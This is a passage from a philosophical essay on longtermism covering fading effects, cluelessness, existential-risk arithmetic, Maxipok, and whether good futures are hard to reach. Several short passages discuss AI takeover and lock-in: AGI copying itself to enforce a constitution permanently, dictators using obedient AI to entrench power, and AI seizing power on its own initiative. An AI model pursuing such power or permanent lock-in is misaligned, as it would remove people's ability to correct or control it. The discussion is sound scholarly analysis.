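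For a civilisation that stays in the Solar System, *r* must be below about one in 83 million, which Tarsney considers very demanding. The threshold rises to 0.006 under the more generous assumptions that $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten billion and that the Solar System would come to hold 100 times as much value as it does today.

Nobody knows *r*, and Tarsney argues that relying on a single best guess is a mistake. Even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, given that it does, only a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or lower, preventing catastrophe is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health spending. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we maximise expected value, although it may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

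Fading is a bigger problem for efforts to improve institutions or values than for efforts to ensure survival. Tarsney expects these improvements to have a higher *r*, because later generations can more easily reverse them or make them anyway. Using the table's figures, a reform with an *r* of one in 1,000 would have about a hundred-millionth of the value of a project with an *r* of one in 100,000, even if both had the same chance of success and made the same difference at each star.

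### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Tarsney's calculation requires a probability for each possible effect, and the cluelessness objection is that we often have no adequate basis for choosing one. Even a trip to the shops might delay a stranger by a few seconds, change which child that stranger later conceives, and so change who is alive centuries from now.

Greaves argued in 2016 that unforeseeable effects like these need not trouble us, because they cancel out in expectation. We have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if we go shopping than if we stay home. She thinks the serious problem, which she calls "complex cluelessness", arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of a country's later population, and a larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on natural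 resources. Being unsure which of these effects is larger doesn't mean they cancel out.

Some philosophers would represent this uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. On this view, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Suppose a health programme will save 333 lives soon, but its expected effect on later lives ranges from a loss of 10,000 to a gain of 20,000, depending on the assignment. The programme is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

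So cluelessness also threatens the case for ordinary charity. We can conclude that near-term effects should decide only if we also accept the principle that we may set aside long-run effects when we cannot tell whether they are good or bad. The health programme then looks clearly worthwhile because of the 333 lives. This principle matches how most people make decisions, but it needs its own defence, since the effects it sets aside may be far larger than the ones it counts.

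Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, deny that we are clueless about every attempt to help the far future. They think it is too pessimistic to say that research on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. By their estimate, $1 billion of it would cut existential risk by at least one in 100,000. They grant that someone with sufficiently pessimistic beliefs would prefer bed nets against malaria. If we expected only 10^14 future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thought that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk, the research would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets. They find that combination of beliefs unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

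That calculation shows how small the benefit would have to be, but a deeper worry is that the effect could be harmful. Safety research, for example, might give companies the confidence to release dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include a "catchall" possibility for everything we haven't thought of. This keeps the calculation coherent, but we still have to decide how good or bad the catchall is likely to be for each option.

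Keeping options open avoids part of this problem, because we don't need to know which future is best. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research on how to help the far future, or saving money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. Either could be worthwhile even if no direct action today would help. But we would still need some reason to think that later people will use the knowledge or money well. Predicting that is difficult, but less difficult than also predicting what an ideal society would be like.

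### When high risk makes safety less valuable

According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues in his 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* that greater pessimism about existential risk should make us much less enthusiastic about reducing it. People who think humanity is in great danger usually conclude nearly the opposite, that reducing the danger is especially valuable.

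A simple model shows why. Suppose that every century humanity survives has a value of 1, and that each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its future, including this century, is

$$1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{r}.$$

Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01/*r* centuries. This is 0.05 centuries at a risk of 20% a century, and 0.5 at 2%. The gain is a tenth as large at the higher risk because humanity would probably go extinct soon anyway. If the same effort instead removes a fixed share of this century's risk, such as a tenth, it adds 0.1 centuries whatever the risk is.

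The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, reducing risk would be overwhelmingly valuable only if the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk then falls below 1% a century, and each century is more valuable than the one before. The table below leaves out the growth in value and assumes the risk eventually falls to 0.1% a century.

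| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future, in centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 4 | 0.05 |
| 2% for ever | 49 | 0.5 |
| 20% for 1 century, then 0.1% | 800 | 10 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 15 | 0.19 |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 4 | 0.05 |

The reply works well only if the danger ends soon. After 50 centuries with a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct, so the safe period that follows adds almost nothing.

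Thorstad finds the arguments for a short time of perils unconvincing, and Tarsney also gives reasons to doubt it. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but would protect it much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Most of the dangers that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and new technology may keep creating more.

However, even a small chance that the danger will end soon makes a large difference. Suppose we are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after this century. The expected gain from a one-percentage-point reduction is then 0.15 centuries, three times what it would be if we were certain the danger was permanent. Thorstad's readers would need to be very confident that no such safe period is coming to dismiss the large gains.

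Another Thorstad paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, makes a related criticism. According to a summary of the paper, longtermists often calculate the value of reducing the total risk over a long future, rather than the risk in one century. But humanity's chance of surviving the whole period must be at least as large as the reduction. Bostrom, for example, valued cutting the risk of losing a billion years of human life by a millionth of one percentage point. Humanity would then need at least that much chance of lasting the full billion years, which requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. A project that only makes the next hundred years safer cannot bring the average that low.

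Thorstad's argument weakens claims of astronomical value much more than it weakens the case for safety. With eight billion people alive throughout each century, a gain of 0.05 centuries is 40 billion years of life. At Tarsney's figure of 10,000 healthy years for $1 million, it would cost about $4 trillion to produce the same benefit through health programmes, even if returns never diminished. Someone who expects risk to stay high for ever, and values only the next few centuries, should therefore still pay a great deal to make humanity one percentage point safer.

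### Whether we must do what is best

Even if long-run effects make an option the best one, we may not be obliged to choose it. Most people think they may sometimes put their own lives and families first, and that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill try to bridge this gap with a "stakes-sensitivity argument", which has two premises:

1. We ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.
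2. The most important decisions that people face today meet these conditions.

We therefore ought to choose an option close to the best in those decisions. If long-run effects determine which options are best, we ought to choose by those effects. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Their principle leaves room for absolute rules, such as a ban on torture, and for a permission to save one's own child however much others would lose. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle "an extremely modest principle", and adds that good people want to act well, which involves more than doing their duty.

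In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen (2019) replies to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that the long-run option is often the best one, but denies that high stakes are enough to make it a duty. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers would miss the game. If enough small pleasures can add up to more value than Jones's relief, it is sometimes permissible to refuse the better outcome however much value is at stake.

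One could object that rescuing Jones must be the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Sparing a large group a slightly milder pain is better than sparing Jones his, sparing a much larger group a still milder pain is better again, and so on until the harm is only the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than rescuing Jones. Mogensen denies that duties are transitive in the same way, so we may still have a duty to rescue him.

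Some moral views limit how far small benefits to different people can add up. Mogensen doesn't use such views to argue for the near term, even though many longtermist projects offer each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit. If tiny chances counted as trivial benefits, we would have to treat one identified patient before vaccinating an entire population, even if the vaccine would save millions of lives. Greaves and MacAskill add that, by the same reasoning, a Briton in the Second World War could have permissibly refused to fight, since one more soldier made little difference to anyone else's prospects. Karri Heikkinen thinks that longtermism conflicts with these views, and that longtermists should argue against them instead of trying to accommodate them.

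Mogensen's main objection concerns people whose existence depends on our choices. In his example, Hiroko has an infection, and any child she conceives now will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well and agrees that waiting would be better. But the blind child would have a good life and could not otherwise have existed, so conceiving now would leave nobody worse off.

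Mogensen thinks it is plausible that Hiroko has no duty to wait. She could permissibly have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were a sighted one. He finds the available explanations of why she must nevertheless have the sighted child instead of the blind one unsatisfactory. If she may choose the worse option once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice, even though enough repetitions would add up to an enormous loss of value.

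Policies that affect the distant future also change who will be born, so raising the average wellbeing of later generations usually means that happier people will exist instead of other happy people. Our intuition that we have a duty to bring this about is weaker than in Hiroko's case. Few people think parents must delay having a healthy child to have a different one with exceptionally good eyesight.

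Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create a duty by distinguishing reasons that can justify an act from reasons that can require it. Saving a stranger at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but nobody is required to take that risk, even if they would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. The happiness of a possible person might likewise justify creating that person without requiring anyone to do so. In one version of his view, however, the misery of a possible person can create a requirement, so people might still have a duty to prevent a future full of suffering.

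Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who don't yet exist. If a change in identities removed our duties, governments would have little obligation to prevent that damage. This is a strong reply, since few people would accept that conclusion. And even if Mogensen is right, he shows only that people *may* let near-term effects decide, not that they must.

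Some views go further and give no weight to creating additional people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that improving the lives of people who would not otherwise exist doesn't make the world better. A painless extinction would then be bad mainly for the people alive at the time. Greaves and MacAskill respond that many dangers from AI would leave a huge population in existence either way, and how well those people lived would depend on who took control. On several person-affecting views, the happier population would still be better, although on some, populations made up of different people can't be compared.

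These views mainly weaken the case for preventing extinction, while the claim that effects fade over time mainly weakens the case for improving institutions. Someone who accepted both would have little reason to put the far future first.

### What could make effects last

The best evidence on how long political choices last comes from close votes. In *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that US states have put to close referendums since 1900. Proposals that narrowly pass should be similar in most other ways to proposals that narrowly fail, so later differences probably come from the vote itself. Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

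Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and in referendums outside the United States. But the effect was smaller for policies that affected more people directly or had received more news coverage. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because many that failed would have passed later. Failed proposals in Congress also often returned and passed in a weaker form. Tarsney worries about such cases, in which someone else would soon have made the same change.

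A century is still short compared with the periods in Tarsney's model. Just after a vote, the difference between passing and failing is close to 100 percentage points. If it fell to 40 points after a century and kept shrinking at the same rate, only about a hundredth of a percentage point would remain after 1,000 years. That is a rate of about 0.9% a year, nearly 70 times the highest rate at which Tarsney's spending on the far future would beat public health. The fading might slow as a policy ages, but we can't learn from a study of the last century whether it does so for thousands of years.

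Some institutions have lasted much longer. Greaves and MacAskill mention King's School in Canterbury, founded in 597, and the money Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, which was still growing 200 years later. They argue that if such funds had a 2% chance of failing each year, a Texas school fund founded in 1854 would have had only about a one-in-thirty chance of surviving to the present. However, surviving funds are easier to find than funds that failed and left few records.

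MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that new technology could make institutions last far longer than any have so far. Human rulers die, and their successors have different aims. An artificial general intelligence told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. The first division of space could also last, because attackers would have to travel or strike across light years, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted.

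Shorter-lived events could matter if they influence who controls these technologies. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty. If artificial general intelligence arrives during those twenty years, the dictator could make the regime permanent. In Tarsney's terms, the rate of nullifying events would be high before the regime became permanent and very low afterwards.

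Thorstad doubts that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity on their own initiative. Most people would find more money useful, but they don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. Similarly, advanced AI systems might find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. But this doubt doesn't affect much of the argument for lock-in, since human rulers could use obedient AI systems to make their own power permanent.

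A better objection is that an AI with fixed goals would still revise its beliefs and concepts. An AI charged with protecting "the liberty of every person" for a million years would have to decide whether digital minds are persons, and whether someone who has edited their own desires is free. New discoveries could change its answers, and therefore the society it enforces. If it refused to learn, it would become worse at governing and at defending itself.

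Its designers could tell it to ask a stored copy of the original system how to interpret the rules. But the copy might not understand the question without learning about later discoveries, and learning about them might change its mind too. MacAskill and Assadi point out that rulers could also avoid arguments that might change their values. But it would be hard to avoid all such arguments while learning enough science to stay in power.

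This makes it less likely that anyone could fix every detail of the future, but it doesn't show that all starting points would lead to the same outcome. An AI that protects liberty and an AI that glorifies a dead dictator could both learn a great deal and still pursue very different goals. Early choices matter only if some of that difference lasts, though the society can change in other ways.

People who doubt that our actions have lasting effects might still think that extinction is permanent. That view supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, because existential catastrophes also include tyrannies that never end, and if every tyranny eventually collapses, there are no such catastrophes to prevent. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a sceptic about lasting effects should maximise only the chance that civilisation with human origins survives. Such a sceptic might not even prioritise preventing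 an AI takeover, because a civilisation of AI systems built by humans would continue after we were gone.

Smaller disasters may also have permanent effects. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden describe their research on whether the world's population would recover from a catastrophe that killed 10% of it. If it recovered even partly, the catastrophe would reduce the number of future lives by less than 10%, and preventing extinction would save more future lives per present life saved than preventing the catastrophe. But if the population stayed 10% smaller for ever, both would save the same number of future lives per present life saved.

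Alexandrie and Eden tested three models of population growth. Only the Malthusian model, in which people have more children when resources per person are higher, clearly predicted a recovery after a disaster that killed people but spared buildings and machines. None of the models clearly predicted a recovery when the disaster destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, because the survivors would have the same capital and resources per person as before and so no economic reason to have larger families.

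## How much good futures differ in value

Even if people today can improve the far future in lasting ways, Maxipok could still be a good guide, provided likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad, as Bostrom suggested. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a precise version of this idea and calls it Dichotomy.

### Two versions of Dichotomy

Dichotomy is the claim that the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two narrow ranges, one near zero and the other very high. On this view, our actions can change how likely each range is, but they cannot move the value outside those ranges.

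MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions to get from Dichotomy to Maxipok. The first is that we can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the low range. The second is that moving a future within its range changes its value by much less than the gap between the ranges. If both hold, almost all the good an act can do comes from making catastrophe less likely, so the best acts overall will also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

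The high range would have to be very narrow for Dichotomy to support Maxipok. Suppose we have an 80% chance of reaching that range, and futures in it are worth 0.97 on average. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.00097 to expected value. Raising the average from 0.97 to 0.9713 would add slightly more. Dichotomy therefore supports Maxipok only if even improvements this small are noticeably harder to make than small cuts in risk.

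The average value of the future is not enough to decide which work to prioritise. *How binary is longterm value* compares several possible distributions that all have an average of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to a maximum of 1. If nearly every future is worth either 0 or 1, reducing existential risk looks especially useful. If all values in between are equally likely, there is more reason to work on several kinds of trajectory change.

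Dichotomy could be true for two opposite reasons. The first is that almost every future in which humanity survives may be close to the best, either because good futures are easy to reach or because later generations would converge on the right values. Following Maxipok would then mostly mean preventing extinction. The second is that a few futures may be so good that nearly all the others are worthless by comparison. Most futures in which humanity survives would then count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would mean steering towards the few best ones, much as MacAskill recommends.

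Cotton-Barratt's weaker version says that most harmful lock-ins would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Futures without such a lock-in could still vary widely in value. His version would be true if most of the lock-ins we might face resembled a tyranny in which almost nothing of value remains, but false if most resembled the world government that makes the future 5% worse.

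### Why a happy society might fall far short

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close in value to a best feasible future, and "fussy" if few do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if it implies that the chance of a mostly-great future is less than 1%, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

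MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is common-sense utopia, the society of a hundred billion free and very happy people. They argue that it could have serious flaws its people would not notice, though someone with easygoing liberal views might think abundance and freedom are enough to make it mostly great.

A good future society might stay small because nobody already alive would gain from a larger population. Its digital beings might suffer very little but be owned by humans, and on some views it is wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work. But if digital beings could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. The society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Or it might allow some suffering out of respect for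 people's autonomy, which would be a grave mistake if suffering matters far more than happiness.

Past societies had flaws of this kind. Slavery and the subjugation of women were common for thousands of years, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People's contentment is weak evidence that their society is close to the best. Future people might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with much less than they could have had. People who get what they wanted also often find that they want more, so a future that looks nearly ideal to us might look far from ideal to those living in it.

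These examples show that no society could satisfy every moral theory. A utopia is badly flawed on one theory if it owns its digital beings, and on another if it gives them the vote. But this doesn't mean the correct theory is hard to satisfy. If only one or two of these issues matter on the correct theory, a society could easily get them right by luck. To show that a near-best future is a narrow target, MacAskill and Moorhouse need a single theory that has many requirements, or one very strict requirement.

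### Value as a product of factors

They offer a simple model of a theory with many demands, in which the value of the future is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever values the others take. A future full of happy, free clones would do well on the first two factors but badly on diversity.

Because the factors multiply, one low score can make the product low even when the others are high. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

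Each factor has an average of one half, so the expected value of the future is

$$E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N,$$

and the probability that its value is no higher than *x* is

$$P(V \le x) = x\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{(-\ln x)^k}{k!}.$$

With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in the model, although their formal definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. The chance of a mostly-great future, one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future, is about 1.5% using the 99.9th percentile and 0.6% using the 99.99th.

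The results change a great deal if the factors are correlated, or if a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The first row below shows the original model, and the other two show extreme alternatives.

| Assumption about the five factors | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance of at least half the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
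| Always equal to one another, and multiplied | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Independent, and averaged | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 69% |

The factors would be correlated if they had a common cause. For example, a society with good judgement might make good decisions about both digital beings and population size. But even if the factors were perfectly correlated, a mostly-great future would be only 13% likely.

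Whether some goods can make up for the lack of others matters more. If plenty of beauty and friendship can fully make up for a lack of freedom, most futures are mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the future to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain. That person may be much worse off than someone without the problem, which is a good reason to doubt full compensation. But the example does not show that the factors multiply, because a theory that adds up goods and bads could explain it by giving severe pain a lot of weight.

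The range of each factor is also an assumption. If every factor were certain to score at least 0.9, the product of five would be at least 0.59. The model therefore shows how a theory could be fussy, but it is not evidence that the correct theory is fussy.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that there could be hundreds of factors, and that the average future might then have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. In the original model, 66 factors are enough to bring the average product down to about 10^-20. But hardly any future would do well on 66 independent factors, so the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, would score only about 5 × 10^-18. The average future would still have about 0.3% of that value. With 200 factors, nearly all the expected value would come from futures rarer than one in 10,000, so the average would be hundreds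 of thousands of times higher than the 99.99th percentile. The definition of a best feasible future then no longer makes sense, so the model cannot support such an extreme conclusion.

The five-factor model also provides a test of Cotton-Barratt's version of Dichotomy. If the future would otherwise have been worth 0.48, about 81% of lock-ins that fix all five factors at random would leave less than a tenth of that value. The share falls to about 32% if the future would otherwise have been worth only 0.03, the average. A lock-in that fixes one factor and does not affect the others has at most a 10% chance of leaving less than a tenth of the value. Cotton-Barratt's version is therefore more plausible for regimes that control everything than for a permanent rule on a single issue, such as the ownership of digital beings. Its plausibility also depends on humanity doing well if it avoids lock-in.

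### Which theories are easy to satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse also take a more systematic approach, asking how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a linear theory, twice the resources can produce twice the value. A mostly-great future then requires people to use most of the accessible universe in nearly the best way. If they used 70% of the resources at 70% of the greatest possible efficiency, the future would have only 49% of the greatest achievable value.

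Whether an upper limit on value makes a theory much easier to satisfy depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose first that it applies to the universe as a whole, and that a universe with total wellbeing *W* has value *W*/(*W* + 1). Humanity can add at most one unit of wellbeing. If the universe is otherwise empty, adding half a unit achieves two thirds of the value that humanity could add. But if other civilisations already enjoy 1,000 units, adding half a unit achieves barely more than half of what humanity could add. Value is then almost exactly proportional to the wellbeing humanity adds, so the theory is linear in practice. The universe may well be large enough to contain that much wellbeing, since the part we can observe is probably a tiny fraction of the whole. Such theories also oddly imply that the best choice today can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived.

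The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. This avoids the problem of the aliens but conflicts with stochastic dominance, the plausible principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of total goodness and a higher chance of reaching some levels.

Such a theory must also specify how to combine goods, such as happy lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Let *g* be the amount of goods, *b* the amount of bads and *v* a function with an upper limit. The theory could count goods and bads separately or jointly:

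$$\text{separately: } v(g) + v(-b), \qquad \text{jointly: } v(g-b).$$

Suppose *v*(*x*) is *x*/(*x* + 1) for positive amounts, and *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*). One society has ten units of goods and one of bads, and a smaller society has five units of goods and no bads. If we value goods and bads separately and then add the values, the larger society is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the smaller one 0.83. If we value them jointly, by subtracting bads from goods first, the larger society is better, at 0.90 to 0.83.

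Separate counting can make a theory extremely strict about bads. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star has a value of 0.8, where the upper limit is 1, and that an equally large amount of suffering has a value of −0.8. Suppose also that civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems within reach, and that all of them are wonderful except one, which contains that amount of suffering. The goods are worth almost exactly 1, but the one terrible star system brings the total down to 0.2, which is too low for a mostly-great future.

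Joint counting is far more forgiving, since enough happiness can outweigh a great deal of suffering. But it has a problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "scale tipping". If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly, it would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise its value from 0 to 0.8. It seems absurd that such a tiny change could make the future mostly great.

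MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible theories are fussy, because the easygoing ones are a narrow group with serious problems. I agree that this makes easygoing theories less likely, but the argument is weaker than it looks. We can't judge how likely fussy theories are to be true by how many we can list. And if scale tipping is a reason to doubt joint counting, we should also doubt separate counting, because it lets one bad star system spoil 10^22 good ones.

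Other easygoing views may also be defensible. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse mentions people who care mainly about their own part of the universe and want only that the rest contain nothing morally repugnant. They might get nearly everything they want while others give up little. Moorhouse thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

Even an easygoing theory supports Dichotomy only if its limit is neither too high nor too low. The limit has to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it. But if it were so low that today's world was already close to it, a long future could add little value, and there would be much less reason to prioritise the far future.

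### A limit on goodness but not on badness

Many people find it plausible that goodness has an upper limit, but a limit on badness is much harder to believe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in lifelong agony. A new technology could painlessly end civilisation before this happens, but if it failed, there would be ten times as many sufferers. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. That conclusion seems at least fairly plausible, whereas a paradise ten times as large does not seem nearly ten times as good.

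If goodness has a limit and badness does not, bad futures could range in value from slightly below zero to enormously negative, rather than staying within the narrow range near zero that Dichotomy requires. Making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could then be worth more than anything else.

It could also make human survival bad in expectation. Suppose that a utopia around one star nearly reaches the upper limit of 1, and that using all 10^22 accessible star systems to create suffering would be worth −10^22. If the probability of that outcome is *q*, and every other surviving future is worth 1, the expected value of survival is

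$$(1-q) - 10^{22}q,$$

which is negative if *q* is greater than about one in 10^22. On this theory, extinction would be better than survival unless we were almost unimaginably sure of avoiding the worst outcome. MacAskill and Assadi use this as an objection to defending Maxipok with bounded value, since Maxipok recommends protecting humanity from extinction.

Even if beings who can end their own lives would not go on living in agony, the creators of a hell on this scale could take that choice away, for example if they made suffering beings in order to threaten people who care about them. No argument about human behaviour could make us confident that the chance of such a hell is below one in 10^22. A better objection to the calculation is that it lets a tiny probability outweigh everything else. Avoiding that kind of reasoning is one of the main attractions of bounded value. Someone who limits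 goodness for this reason has the same reason to limit badness, even though that limit seems implausible.

### Are the best uses of resources a thousand times better?

A linear theory could support Dichotomy in the opposite way, if nearly every likely future is almost worthless compared with the best. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is vastly better than almost anything else people are likely to make, a future in which they make it everywhere will be enormously good, and any other future will be close to worthless by comparison.

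This claim compares the average value of two groups of resource uses. The first group contains likely uses that are better than nothing but less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The second contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. On this claim, the first group's average value is less than a thousandth of the second's.

*No Easy Eutopia* can argue that linear theories are fussy without relying on a thousandfold difference in value between the best uses and ordinary good ones. If ordinary good uses were a tenth as valuable as the best, a future without any valorium would be worth 0.1, far short of a mostly great future. But it would not be close to worthless, and doubling its value would be a major achievement.

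The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter have no value doesn't support the claim, because it doesn't show that nearly all future uses of matter will have none. People don't arrange matter at random. For example, almost no possible arrangements of metal and plastic are working cars, yet car companies reliably make working cars.

The better evidence comes from reports of extreme experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. If we take this literally and suppose the bliss lasted five seconds, each second was worth over 60 million seconds of ordinary life. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would have made the trade. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity followed a Pareto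 distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few enormous values, this result would imply that average intensity was infinite unless something capped it. But few people can measure the intensity of their memories well enough for the survey to support this conclusion.

Other evidence suggests that the differences are smaller. Sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. This would limit differences within one kind of experience, but large differences between kinds are still possible. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, yet vastly better than eating ice cream.

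MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years of experiences as good as the best of their life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 0.08% of ten years, so someone who thought the best possible experience was more than about 1,200 times better than the best of their life should choose the three days. Most people's intuitions seem to favour the first option, or at least to be unclear. But this compares the best possible experiences with the best that humans already have, so the best possible experiences could still be a thousand times better than ordinary ones.

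We may also intuitively underestimate how good experiences could become. In a few minutes, a predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but nothing can improve them by as much in that time. This may be why humans feel intense pain more easily than intense joy. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain. If experience depends on computation, though, there must be some limit to how good it can be, because a given amount of energy can support only a limited amount of computation.

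The question is even harder on other theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing is getting what we want, we would have to know whether a being that wants a good life a thousand times more strongly than we do also gains a thousand times more from having it. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the thousandfold claim. Their agnosticism seems right to me, because we can't use any of this evidence to tell a factor of ten from a factor of ten thousand.

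### If variety matters

The argument from valorium assumes that every copy of the best thing is as valuable as the first. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of a theory that MacAskill is developing with Tarsney, denies this. It compares a universe of extremely varied and very good lives with a universe of endless copies of the best of those lives. Standard theories favour the universe of copies because it contains more total wellbeing. MacAskill thinks the varied universe is better.

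The theory places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. A happy experience lights up its place on the map and the area around it. More experiences of the same kind make the area brighter, but each adds less than the last, and brightness has a maximum. The value of a universe is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience, an area that receives a total wellbeing of *x* has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). A universe that repeats one kind of experience forever can light up that kind and at most five of its neighbours, so its value stays below 6, while a varied universe can approach 9. In the full theory, each experience lights up only a tiny part of the map, so endless copies of one experience would fall much further short of a varied universe.

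In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concludes that a near-best future would be "a very narrow target" if the theory is roughly right. Even a future full of joyful and very different lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all based on human lives, with no alien-like minds. This supports fussiness but not Dichotomy, because the value of the future would rise gradually as a civilisation lit up more of the map. The target may also be less narrow than MacAskill suggests. If people have almost no chance of exploring most of the map, even the best feasible future would leave most of it dark, and a future of human-like lives would compare better with it.

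The theory could also avoid the result that one terrible star system spoils 10^22 good ones. It counts goods and bads separately, but its upper limit is so high that small amounts of either add up almost linearly. The draft leaves open whether suffering has a limit too. If suffering has no limit, survival could again be bad in expectation, but if it has one, more suffering would hardly worsen a universe already full of similar suffering. MacAskill considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

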